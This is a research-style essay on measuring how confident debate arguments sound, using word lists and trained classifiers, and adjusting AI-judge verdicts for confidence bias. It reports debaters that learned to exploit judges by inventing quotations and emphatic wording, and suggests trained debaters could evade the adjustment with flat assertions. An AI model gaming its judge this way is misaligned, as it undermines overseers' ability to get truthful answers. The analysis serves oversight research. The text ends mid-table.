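# Measuring expressed confidence in debate arguments and adjusting language-model verdicts for it

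## Debates, judges and the words that signal certainty

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot easily answer alone. Two AI debaters argue with each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, reads the exchange and decides who wins.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the whole debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Training pushes each debater to raise its chance of winning.

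"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to think of passports because Alice, who wants to win, brings them up. The method depends on the claim that, in such exchanges, refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

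Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Each debater named a digit, and the two took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. The judge, a small image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. The debaters wrote no sentences, so tone could not affect the verdict as it can in debates in ordinary language.

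In the original proposal, debaters choose what to argue, but most experiments assign them positions, because testing whether truth wins requires someone to argue for the false answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had their models argue for the right answer exactly half the time and let only the debaters read the story in question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes, Valentine and colleagues (2024) presented each debate in two versions, with the answers swapped between the speakers, so that a judge's preference for one position on the page could not be mistaken for accuracy.

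For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three turns each, in at most 100 words a turn. Human judges, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the subject, picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Among the language-model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .068).

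### Why a judge swayed by tone defeats the purpose

Expressed confidence is how certain a text sounds to a reader, which may differ from the actual confidence of the person or model that wrote it. If a judge favors arguments that sound more certain, a debater with a false answer can win by writing "undoubtedly" where an honest opponent writes "probably". Debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that assumption fails if changing one adverb can decide the verdict.

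Training would make this worse, since debaters learn whatever wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model both to write solutions to mathematics problems, as a generator, and to argue against them, as a critic. A weaker judge, which was not trained, voted eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the critic's was the remainder, so a phrase that flips one vote raises a debater's reward by 0.125.

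When the critic could write up to 150 words, it became more aggressive and used bold type and emphatic language. Against a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, it invented quotations, wrote in capitals and easily swayed the judge. These observations come from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues did not measure how many votes the emphasis won by itself. Debate still did better than training a single player against the same judge, with a peak accuracy of 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for longer. But the researchers had to limit the critic's length to get these results, and they think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge by default when nothing restrains them.

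Manipulative writing can sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits and then rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style, choosing right and wrong sides alike. The 369 participants moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is limited evidence about tone, partly because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had already moved at least one of six language models, which favoured finding an effect. They also did not test confidence wording. Their four styles were anchoring on early information, logical fallacies, jargon and length, some of which change the argument as well as its tone.

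Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, but answered that the opponent can point out the deception. That works if the judge then checks what the opponent says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a format in which only one side speaks, on coding and logic tasks. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. A judge that relies on testimony in this way has little to go on besides the speaker's tone.

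Ignoring confidence would also be a mistake. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent may attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. A judge who marks down every "probably" works against both ideas. Confidence bias is therefore only the weight a judge gives to expressed confidence beyond its value as evidence of which side is right.

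### Hedges, boosters and their finer classes

An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how certain the writer is, such as "probably" or "undoubtedly". A hedge is a marker that lowers expressed certainty, and a booster is one that raises it.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, built a taxonomy of markers of certainty and uncertainty from earlier linguistics research, their own examples and phrases supplied by crowd workers. They divide the markers into weakeners and strengtheners, and use "booster" only for strengtheners that assert certainty outright. The finer classes differ in what the marker acts on.

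| Class | What the writer does with it | Example from a debate | Effect on certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximator | Loosens the content of the claim | "The aircraft carried **about** a hundred passengers." | Lowers |
| Plausibility shield | Keeps the claim whole and commits to it less | "**I think** the aircraft carried passengers." | Lowers |
| Outright booster | Asserts certainty | "The aircraft was **undoubtedly** on a test flight." | Raises |
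| Factive verb | Takes the truth of the claim for granted | "We **know** that the service never existed." | Raises, with rare exceptions |
| Evidential marker | Says where the information came from | "**According to** the accident report, the aircraft caught fire." | Either |

Approximators such as "about" make confidence harder to measure, because a writer can be sure that an aircraft carried about a hundred passengers. Zhou and colleagues left approximators out of their test phrases because trivia questions have discrete answers. Debates are full of quantities, so anyone measuring confidence in them has to decide whether "about" counts as doubt.

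Factive verbs signal certainty less openly than boosters. An opponent can directly contest a claim marked "undoubtedly", but "we know that" presents the claim as already agreed, so the opponent must first challenge that assumption. Evidential markers can strengthen or weaken a claim depending on their wording. Zhou and colleagues code "Wikipedia claims" as a weakener and "Wikipedia confirms" as a strengthener. They also record whether the writer names a source, which separates "according to the latest research" from "I've heard".

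Language models' responses to these classes don't depend only on whether a marker weakens or strengthens a claim. Zhou and colleagues placed fifty phrases, one at a time, after trivia questions and had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, complete the answer. It was right 47% of the time after weakeners and 40% after strengtheners, and factive verbs caused the gap. On questions about capital cities, accuracy fell to 14% with "We realize it's" but was 100% with many other phrases. Completing an answer is a different task from comparing two arguments, so these figures don't directly show how models judge debates. They suggest, though, that a single scale from hedge to booster may miss part of what a model responds to.

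Words that signal certainty can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues read a hundred uses of "100%" in questions and answers posted online. The writers negated it in 44 of them, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and expressed complete certainty in only three. Expressed confidence depends on how a reader understands the text, and these words are clues to it.

### One pair of arguments

An invented pair of arguments illustrates the classes. The question, taken from Carro and colleagues, is whether an accident with a supersonic aircraft in 2000 happened on a commercial flight (true) or a test flight (false). The debater arguing for the true statement hedges.

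> The aircraft that crashed in 2000 was probably on a commercial flight. According to press reports, it carried about a hundred passengers, and the airline suspended its supersonic service afterwards. I think a test flight would have had only crew aboard, though I may be missing some details.

The debater with the false statement is emphatic.

> The aircraft that crashed in 2000 was undoubtedly on a test flight. We know that supersonic passenger service never existed, and the accident clearly demonstrated why. Engineers warned that the design was not safe, and they were absolutely right. There was definitely no commercial market for the crash to disrupt.

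Each argument has 50 words, so a judge's bias toward longer text cannot favour either. The hedged argument contains three plausibility shields ("probably", "I think", "may"), an approximator ("about") and an evidential marker ("According to press reports"). The emphatic one contains four boosters ("undoubtedly", "clearly", "absolutely", "definitely") and two factive verbs ("know", "demonstrated").

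The two arguments also differ in substance. A judge could look up the passengers and the suspended service, whereas the emphatic argument relies on unnamed engineers. A verdict for either side would therefore not show by itself what effect the wording had.

### Three kinds of confidence

"Confidence" can mean three things in a debate like this one, and a confidence score should capture only one of them.

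A debater's internal probability is the chance that the model gives to a statement. Suppose the model behind the emphatic argument gives the test flight a 5% chance but argues for it because the experimenters assigned it that side. Its expressed confidence is still near the top of the scale. The judge's confidence in its own verdict is a third quantity. For example, a judge might read both arguments, choose the commercial flight and report being 60% sure.

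Researchers measure debaters' beliefs and judges' confidence separately. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) recorded the models' beliefs before any debate started. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) asked judges for probabilities, so that a judge who had learned little from a debate could say so. Carro and colleagues asked judges for a rating from 0 to 100 before and after each debate.

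A model's expressed confidence can differ from its internal probability even when nobody assigns it a side. Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3 about fifty worked examples in which a strengthener, such as "I'm sure", followed the answer whenever the model's probability for the correct answer was above one half. On new questions, its answers were right almost as often without a strengthener (78.9%) as with one (79.9%). Weakeners taught the same way were a better guide to accuracy, with 73.8% of the hedged answers right against 82.9% of the others. The test covered only a hundred questions and one old model.

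Expressed confidence is the relevant quantity for measuring confidence bias because the judge sees only the text, so a debater's internal confidence can affect the verdict only through what it writes. The judge's own confidence forms after reading and is a product of the argument's tone, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect being measured.

### From text to adjusted verdict

The remedy first gives each argument a confidence score, which measures the confidence expressed in its text. The score can come from a word list, a trained classifier or a language model acting as rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, the hedged argument might get 0.3 and the emphatic one 0.9.

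The analyst scores the arguments in many debates in the same way, then fits a verdict regression, a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts from features of the two arguments. The confidence score is a covariate, a measured feature whose effect the model can separate from the effects of others, such as length. The adjusted verdict is the model's estimate of how the judge would have decided if both arguments had sounded equally sure.

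Suppose the judge picked the test flight. If the regression shows that a gap of 0.6 in the score usually sways this judge strongly, the adjusted verdict may go to the commercial flight. But if a rater had given the hedged argument 0.5, the gap would be 0.4 and the correction a third smaller, so the false answer might still win.

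## Counting hedges and boosters with word lists

The simplest way to score an argument's confidence is to count its hedges and boosters. An analyst finds every word in the argument that is on a chosen list of hedges or boosters and drops the matches that a nearby "not" cancels. The score is the number of boosters minus the number of hedges, divided by the argument's length. The analyst scores the opponent's argument the same way and includes the difference between the two scores in the verdict regression.

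### Choosing the lists

Linguists compiled the older lists to study academic prose. Hyland's *Metadiscourse* (2005), a book on how writers guide and address their readers, has an appendix of the items he searched for. Hyland notes that this research has mostly covered research articles, textbooks and dissertations, so the same words may not serve the same purpose in a debate.

Psychologists more often use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words in ready-made categories. Its 2001 edition had a tentative category, with words such as "maybe" and "guess", and a certainty category, with words such as "always" and "never". Entries can be stems. In the *LIWC2015 Development Manual*, "hungr*" covers "hungry", "hungrier" and "hungriest". Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, looked at how LIWC is used on large online datasets in forensic and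 security work and concluded that it needs considerable manual checking, which takes away much of its speed.

The other option is to use a short list of words that rarely mislead. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) studies how easily language models change their verdicts on moral dilemmas from Reddit. To measure how sure the models' written explanations sounded, it uses a list of nineteen entries inspired by LIWC's two categories.

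| List | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Hedges | seem*, appear*, might, could, may, perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely, unclear, uncertain |
| Boosters | clearly, obviously, definitely, certainly, undoubtedly, unquestionably, absolutely |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose which words to count by reading examples. In 200 randomly chosen occurrences of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which had looked like hedges, none expressed doubt. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They dropped all three words, along with "would" and "should", which in their texts mostly expressed hypotheses and obligations. They warn that these choices may not suit other subjects, so an analyst working on debates would need to read a sample of debates first.

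### Matching, negation and length

The matching ignores capitalization and respects word boundaries, so "may" is not counted inside "maybe". But it misses "unlikely", because "likely" does not start the word, and the stem "appear*" also matches "appearance".

Word lists need a rule for negation, because people often negate strong words, as Zhou and colleagues found with "100%". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva discard a match if "not", "no", "n't", "never", "neither" or "nor" occurs among the three words before it. Under this rule, "not clearly" counts as neither a booster nor a hedge, although most readers would hear doubt.

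What remains goes into a formula:

confidence score = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

LIWC's *How It Works* describes dividing the number of matches by the total number of words, so 50 matches in a speech of 1,000 words come out as 5.0%. Without this division, long texts look more hedged than they are. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, studied peer reviews from AI conferences, whose reviewers rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The most confident reviewers wrote an average of five hedged sentences per review and the least confident wrote two, but the confident reviews were also longer, at 511 words against 239. Per 100 words, the most confident reviewers wrote about 1.0 hedged sentences and the least confident about 0.8, a difference too small to mean much when the sentence counts are rounded to whole numbers.

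Dividing by word count makes the scores of very short texts unstable, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave out texts under 20 words. One marker changes the score by 5 points in a 20-word text and by 1 point in a 100-word debate turn.

### Scoring the aircraft arguments

In the hedged argument about the aircraft accident, the short list matches two hedges, "probably" and "may", and no boosters. Splitting the text at spaces gives 48 words, not 50, so the score is (0 − 2) ÷ 48 × 100, or −4.2. The emphatic argument has four boosters, all on the list, and no listed hedges in its 50 words, so it scores 8.0. The argument for the false statement therefore scores 12.2 points higher.

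The negation rule removes no boosters here. "Never" comes five words before "clearly", and "not" comes five words before "absolutely". Neither negates the booster, and a three-word window keeps both. A five-word window would delete them and halve the emphatic argument's score to 4.0. The rule also correctly keeps "definitely" in "definitely no commercial market", because the "no" follows the booster and the debater is sure there is no market.

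The short list omits "I think" and "about", as well as the factive verbs "know" and "demonstrated". Counting all of these by hand, but not "According to press reports", gives −8.3 for the hedged argument and 12.0 for the emphatic one, a gap of 20.3. Both counts put the arguments in the same order, but the gap is two thirds larger in the second, so the size of a gap means little except in comparison with other gaps from the same list.

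### Sentences that the count gets wrong

These invented sentences are all things a debater might write about the accident.

| Sentence | Count | What a reader would take from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Passengers may bring one bag." | One hedge | Permission, stated flatly |
| "The certificate lapsed in May." | One hedge | A month, since matching ignores capitals |
| "The aircraft could cross the Atlantic in four hours." | One hedge | An ability, with no doubt about it |
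| "It could not have been a test flight." | One hedge | A firm denial; the "not" comes after the marker |
| "My opponent says it was 'probably' a commercial flight." | One hedge | The opponent's doubt |
| "It crashed on a test flight, perhaps in the afternoon." | One hedge | Doubt about the time of day only |
| "It was a test flight." | Nothing | Complete certainty |

Listed words that express permission or ability, or name a month, will mostly add noise, and a part-of-speech tagger or a list of exceptions can remove some of it. Quoted text is a bigger problem in debates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left it in because their models' explanations rarely contained any, but debaters respond to each other and may quote each other's words. When a confident debater quotes a hesitant opponent, the opponent's hedges count toward the confident debater's score, which moves the two scores closer together.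 Removing quoted text before counting is an easy fix, though it doesn't remove hedges that a debater paraphrases from an opponent.

Word lists do worst on flat assertion, which conveys confidence without any word for the list to match. Without its four boosters, the emphatic argument's remaining 46 words score zero, the same as an argument with one hedge and one booster. Its gap to the hedged argument falls from 12.2 to 4.2, but few readers would think the difference in confidence had shrunk by two thirds. A debater trained on adjusted verdicts could therefore learn to get around the adjustment by dropping words like "undoubtedly" and making the same claims as flat assertions.

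### A hedge list that contains "certainly"

Adding words to a list to catch missed markers can also put boosters among the hedges. Wu and colleagues merged an earlier researcher's list with cues from HedgePeer, a dataset of peer reviews in which annotators marked the uncertain passages. The resulting list has 378 entries and includes "clearly", "certainly", "surely", "undoubtedly", "must" and "always" as hedges.

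Some of these boosters may come from negated phrases. The list also contains "not clearly", "not surely" and "not certain", and a program that splits such phrases into single words would keep the booster and lose the "not". Boosters can also end up among hedges because of their grammatical category. A teaching list of hedging devices from City University of Hong Kong puts "certainly", "definitely" and "clearly" beside "probably" and "possibly" because all five are modal adverbs, though the first three express certainty and the other two express uncertainty.

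The 378-entry list counts six hedges in the hedged aircraft argument ("probably", "about", "think", "would", "may", "some"), or 12.5 per 100 words, and two in the emphatic one ("undoubtedly" and "clearly"), or 4.0 per 100 words. The hedged argument still scores higher, as it should, but the list counts some emphatic words as hedges. Replacing both "absolutely" and "definitely" with "certainly" in the emphatic argument would hardly change its tone but would double its hedge rate to 8.0.

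A total over the whole list obscures differences in hedging because it includes very common words that are used at similar rates regardless of confidence. "Would" and "can" were near the top at every level of reviewer confidence, and their shares barely changed. "Seems", which is usually a hedge, accounted for 11% of uses of the ten most common listed words among the least confident reviewers and 6% among the most confident. Wu and colleagues give a sentence with "we can confidently conclude" as an example of "can" without hedging. They also describe "think" and "see" as more assertive when confident reviewers use them, although both are on their hedge list. They acknowledge that they did not filter the list and that some of its words, including "think", may not be hedges in context.

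### Hedging as a performance

Some hedges sound cautious without specifying what is uncertain. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls these markers performed and separates them from genuine ones, which tie a claim to evidence or to a definite degree of certainty. For example, "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" is genuine. Performed markers include "It depends on how one defines causation" and stock phrases about how nuanced a question is.

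Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average number of markers per sentence and the ratio of the two averages.

| Texts | Performed | Genuine | Genuine markers for each performed one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 0.114 | 0.242 | 2.1 |
| Human experts | 0.057 | 0.283 | 5.0 |
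| Human non-experts | 0.058 | 0.182 | 3.1 |

The models used performed markers at twice the human rate. Their rate of genuine markers lay between those of the two human groups, perhaps because they were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty. A language model did the annotation without a full check against human coders, so the figures could partly reflect which markers that model classifies as empty. Genuine markers are not all hedges, since Bakhshi's genuine adverbs range from "possibly" to "certainly".

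The effect of performed hedging on a count depends on the word list. None of Bakhshi's examples contains a word from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's lists, so with those lists performed hedging would only add length and dilute the other markers. A broader list would catch some of it. The 378-entry list, for example, includes "certain", so it counts "from a certain perspective" as a hedge. If the models kept to the 1,500 words they were asked for, they produced about 0.8 performed markers per 100 words, and a list that caught every one would lower their scores by that much. When the same model argues both sides, most of this effect cancels when one side's score is subtracted from the other's.

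Empty hedges lower a debater's score, and the effect doesn't cancel out if one debater uses more of them than the other. Suppose the emphatic debater adds, "Of course, the history of aviation is nuanced, and perhaps no account is complete." The sentence concedes nothing about the test flight, but it adds one listed hedge and fourteen words, and the score drops from 8.0 to 4.7.

Whether the lower score is a mistake depends on how the judge interprets the added sentence. If the judge takes it as modesty, the score should fall. Bakhshi classified markers by what supports them and did not test how readers respond, so the densities cannot answer this question. They do give reason to doubt that a model's hedges reflect its reasoning, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something similar. Of the three reasoning models whose reasoning they could read, Alibaba's QwQ-32B hedged most, at 3.91 hedges per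 100 words. But it took a side early in 68% of its reasoning traces, compared with 51% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It seriously tested its own conclusion in only 14%, compared with 50% for Claude.

The word lists can miss emphasis in the same way. One of Bakhshi's examples of overclaiming, a sentence about sleep deprivation, begins "Without question" and uses three verbs describing damage, but it scores zero because it contains none of the seven boosters.

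### What a count does well

Anyone can check a word count. Six words produce the 12.2-point gap between the aircraft arguments, and a critic who thinks "may" should not be one of them can remove it and recalculate the gap. A score from a trained classifier or a language-model rater is much harder to trace to particular words.

A word list also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a language model may score it differently on a second run. Counting takes very little computation, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva could check how often their candidate words occurred across some 164,000 explanations, about 15 million words.

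If an analyst wants to know whether the word "undoubtedly" wins votes, counting its occurrences measures the relevant variable without error. But when the count is used as a proxy for how confident the whole argument sounds, it has measurement error, and adjusting for it leaves part of the confidence bias in place.

The easiest part to improve is the subtraction, which assumes that one booster cancels one hedge. Zhou and colleagues' results with GPT-3 give little reason to believe this, since factive verbs had effects of their own. An analyst can keep the hedge rate and the booster rate as separate covariates and estimate from the verdicts how much weight the judge gives to each.

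## Classifiers trained on human ratings of certainty

Word lists depend on an analyst picking the right words in advance. A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labeled, and it can use the words around a marker to identify the marker's function. Some classifiers only detect hedges, while others predict how certain a sentence sounds on a graded scale, which is better suited to a verdict regression.

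### Tagging hedges

*The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition to write programs that sort sentences into factual and uncertain. Two linguists independently marked every cue, a word or phrase that signals uncertainty in its context, and a chief annotator settled their disagreements. Any sentence with at least one cue counted as uncertain. Researchers still used the data to test hedge detectors more than a decade later.

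| Texts | Training sentences | Test sentences | Uncertain test sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology papers and abstracts | 14,541 | 5,003 | 790 (16%) |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 11,111 | 9,634 | 2,234 (23%) |

A program trained on this data can detect phrases that a word list would miss. For example, the linguists marked "raises the question of" as a cue in "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", where no single word expresses doubt. In a harder task on the biology texts, entrants also had to mark the part of the sentence each cue applies to. That would help with "It crashed on a test flight, perhaps in the afternoon", where only the time is in doubt.

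The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are uncertain) with recall (the share of uncertain sentences that the program flags). Flagging every Wikipedia test sentence would score about 38 out of 100. The best entrant in 2010 scored 60.2, and a 2017 system reached 67.52. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You Should Probably Read This*, scored 69.74 by combining words with their grammatical categories. A simpler network with word representations trained on Wikipedia scored 70.24, but they found it by running all their models on the test sentences, so that figure is probably slightly too high. The best biology score they cite is 86.22.

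Wikipedia is harder partly because its labels mix doubt with unsupported emphasis and vague sourcing. The linguists were marking what Wikipedia's editors call weasel words, which make a claim sound important without backing it up. Examples include "perhaps" and "possibly", but also "clearly", "obviously", "It is known" and vague sources such as "experts say". In the emphatic argument about the aircraft accident, a tagger trained on these labels could flag both "the accident clearly demonstrated why" and "Engineers warned", and so count two of its four sentences as uncertain. Both flags would be reasonable criticisms of the argument, but they would move a confidence score in the wrong direction.

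The biology labels avoid this problem, but they have no category for boosters, so "It was a test flight" and "It was undoubtedly a test flight" are both labeled factual. A tagger trained on these labels can therefore replace word counts for hedges, but boosters still have to be measured another way.

Taggers can also label individual words. In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) marked the hedges in 63 spoken retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find them. BERT reached an F1 of 0.908 (where 1 is perfect), compared with 0.712 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which was given only instructions and a few examples. GPT-4o found 85% of the hedges, but 39% of what it flagged was not a hedge under the coding scheme.

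The unusual coding scheme probably explains some of the gap. It counts "like", "just", "thing" and the ending of "circley" as hedges in some contexts, and BERT had thousands of lines to learn these conventions from. So the result mainly shows that a small trained model can reproduce a codebook well. Debaters rarely use hedges like the one in "circley", so a debate tagger would need its own codebook.

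### Predicting a graded rating

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) trained models to predict how certain a sentence sounds to readers. They collected 2,200 candidate findings, half from news articles and half from paper abstracts, and had trained annotators rate their certainty on a six-point scale. Removing sentences that were not findings left 1,551 with ratings. In the first round, at least two people rated each finding, and their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly.

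Some sentences received certainty ratings that a count of their hedges would not predict. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no word from Hyland's list of hedges, but its average rating was 1.5. Another sentence was rated 4.0 although it contains four words from the list, two of which are "apparent" used in a technical term. Across the annotated findings, the number of hedges had a correlation of 0.55 with the certainty rating.

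Even that figure overstates how well hedge counts perform, because Pei and Jurgens selected half of their first thousand findings for containing hedges. Their test set included 200 findings drawn at random, and the table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings.

| Model | All test findings | Random findings only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model using hedge frequencies | −0.02 | −0.02 |
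| Linear model using all words and short phrases | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, a general language model | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT, a language model pre-trained on scientific text | 0.63 | 0.57 |

Hedge frequencies did not predict the ratings here, largely because few ordinary findings contain any hedges. SciBERT did best, with a correlation of 0.57, which was a good result in 2021. But its predictions account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings, which leaves a lot of measurement error.

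Pei and Jurgens also recorded what each expression of certainty was about. Raters scored whole sentences as much less certain when the uncertainty was about whether something is true or will happen, and slightly less certain when it was about a number or an amount. This suggests that approximators such as "about" should get much less weight than "probably".

Two features of the training make the model awkward to use on debates. Its input is limited to 60 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas a debate turn can run to 100 words or more. For the news findings, Pei and Jurgens also kept only the clause after a verb such as "showed that" or "claimed that". The training data therefore has fewer of these verbs than normal prose, though a debater would use them to signal how strong the evidence is.

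### A model trained partly on persuasive arguments

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, revised in 2025, wanted a measure that works outside science writing. They call the quantity linguistic assertiveness, which is close to what expressed confidence means here. They drew 800 texts in equal numbers from five sources:

- arguments by people and language models from a study of persuasiveness by Anthropic
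- posts from Reddit's Change My View forum that changed another user's mind
- reader comments from the *Globe and Mail* newspaper
- explanations by Meta's Llama 3-8B of whether political statements are true
- scientific findings from Pei and Jurgens

Only the Anthropic and Reddit texts are arguments written to persuade, and none of the five sources is a debate between models.

Three expert coders and eleven others rated the texts from 0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 10 (decisive, with no room for doubt). To measure agreement, Ghafouri and colleagues correlated each coder's ratings with the average rating. The fourteen correlations range from 0.495 to 0.813, with a mean of 0.70. The average probably includes the coder's own ratings, which would make 0.70 an overestimate of how well a coder agrees with the others.

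The original comparison covered seven methods. Three used or adapted earlier work: Pei and Jurgens's SciBERT with its original weights, the same model trained further on the new ratings, and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with individual epistemic markers as features. The other four were a small Llama model fine-tuned on the ratings, GPT-4o with only a prompt, and two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, one trained on ratings rounded to one decimal place. On test texts from the same five sources as the training texts, the version trained on rounded ratings did best, with a mean squared error less than half that of the earlier methods.

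Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a harder test that matters more for debate analysis, training on four sources and testing on the fifth. They added two larger Llama models in March 2025. The random forest is missing from this test, so there is no evidence of how well a model built on marker words transfers. Lower numbers are better, and the last column is the unweighted average of the other five.

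| Model | Anthropic arguments | Reddit arguments | News comments | Llama explanations | Scientific findings | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciBERT, original weights | 1.91 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 0.83 | 1.71 |
| SciBERT, fine-tuned | 2.60 | 4.26 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 2.08 | 2.35 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 1.85 | 1.79 | 2.06 | 2.05 | 2.14 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned, rounded (2025) | 1.89 | 1.33 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 1.53 | 1.75 |
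| Llama 11B, fine-tuned, rounded (2025) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.90 | 1.42 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.04 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, rounded | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.05 | 1.08 |

The original SciBERT model does well only on scientific findings, which isn't a fair test because Pei and Jurgens trained it on that dataset. Its error is more than twice as high on the two persuasive sources. Fine-tuning it on the other sources increased its error on both persuasive sources, and its error of 4.26 on Reddit arguments is the worst in the table.

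The gain over earlier work is also smaller in this test. The rounded GPT-4o model cuts the original SciBERT model's average error by 37%, and the 11B Llama model by 49%. On the persuasive texts, training brought little benefit over a plain prompt. Prompted GPT-4o has an average error of 0.91 across the Anthropic and Reddit arguments, compared with 0.90 for the 11B Llama model and 0.97 for the rounded GPT-4o model. With at most 160 texts per source and no confidence intervals, these differences are too small to show which model is better.

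Whether an error of 0.9 is good depends on the scaling. Ghafouri and colleagues standardized the scores before computing the errors but did not give the formula. If the human ratings have a variance of 1 after standardization, a model that gave every text the average rating would have an error of 1. In that case, only the 11B Llama model does better than such a model on all five sources, and not by much.

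### A second group of raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then checked the rounded GPT-4o model against ratings from 467 people from a cross-section of the US population. GPT-4 wrote explanations of whether political statements were true, and GPT-4o produced a more assertive and a less assertive version of each. Each participant rated four explanations, for 1,868 ratings in total. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks.

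The table shows the Spearman correlation, which compares how the model and the participants ranked the explanations.

| Explanations | Correlation between model and people |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.593 |
| Less assertive versions | 0.048 |
| Original versions | 0.400 |
| More assertive versions | 0.372 |

Part of the respectable overall correlation comes from the model telling apart the three versions, which GPT-4o had deliberately made different. Correlations are usually lower within a narrower group of texts, so 0.4 is unsurprising. But the correlation of 0.048 among texts that were all meant to sound unsure is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.67), so the model's ranking did not indicate which of them people found more hesitant.

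This is a serious weakness for a debate analyst. If many honest debaters hedge, the score may separate them from emphatic opponents but fail to distinguish a debater who hedges once from one who hedges every claim.

Some individual scores also look wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, a passage about "the undeniable truth" that calls its opponents "fundamentally misinformed" scored 0.42, while a long explanation that ends by calling a claim about hospital costs difficult to assess scored 0.68. Few readers would rate the second passage as more certain than the first. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

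The hospital example may reflect an ambiguity in the rating itself. A writer can be emphatic about not knowing, as in "The records definitely do not settle what kind of flight it was." The coders were instructed to rate how strongly a statement presents its arguments, so this sentence should score high even though it commits to neither answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recognized the problem and had GPT-4 sort a hundred explanations by whether they asserted that a claim was true, false or neither. GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on 86.7% of them. An analyst could sort debate statements the same way, since a debater who firmly says that the evidence is missing is not overclaiming.

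### From sentences to a whole argument

Models that rate whole texts give one score per argument. A sentence-level model gives one score per sentence, and the analyst has to combine them, usually by taking the mean, the maximum, or the share of sentences that score above some threshold.

Suppose the two debaters in the aircraft example write three sentences each, and a classifier gives them these invented scores on a scale from 1 to 6.

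| Commercial flight (true) | Score | Test flight (false) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
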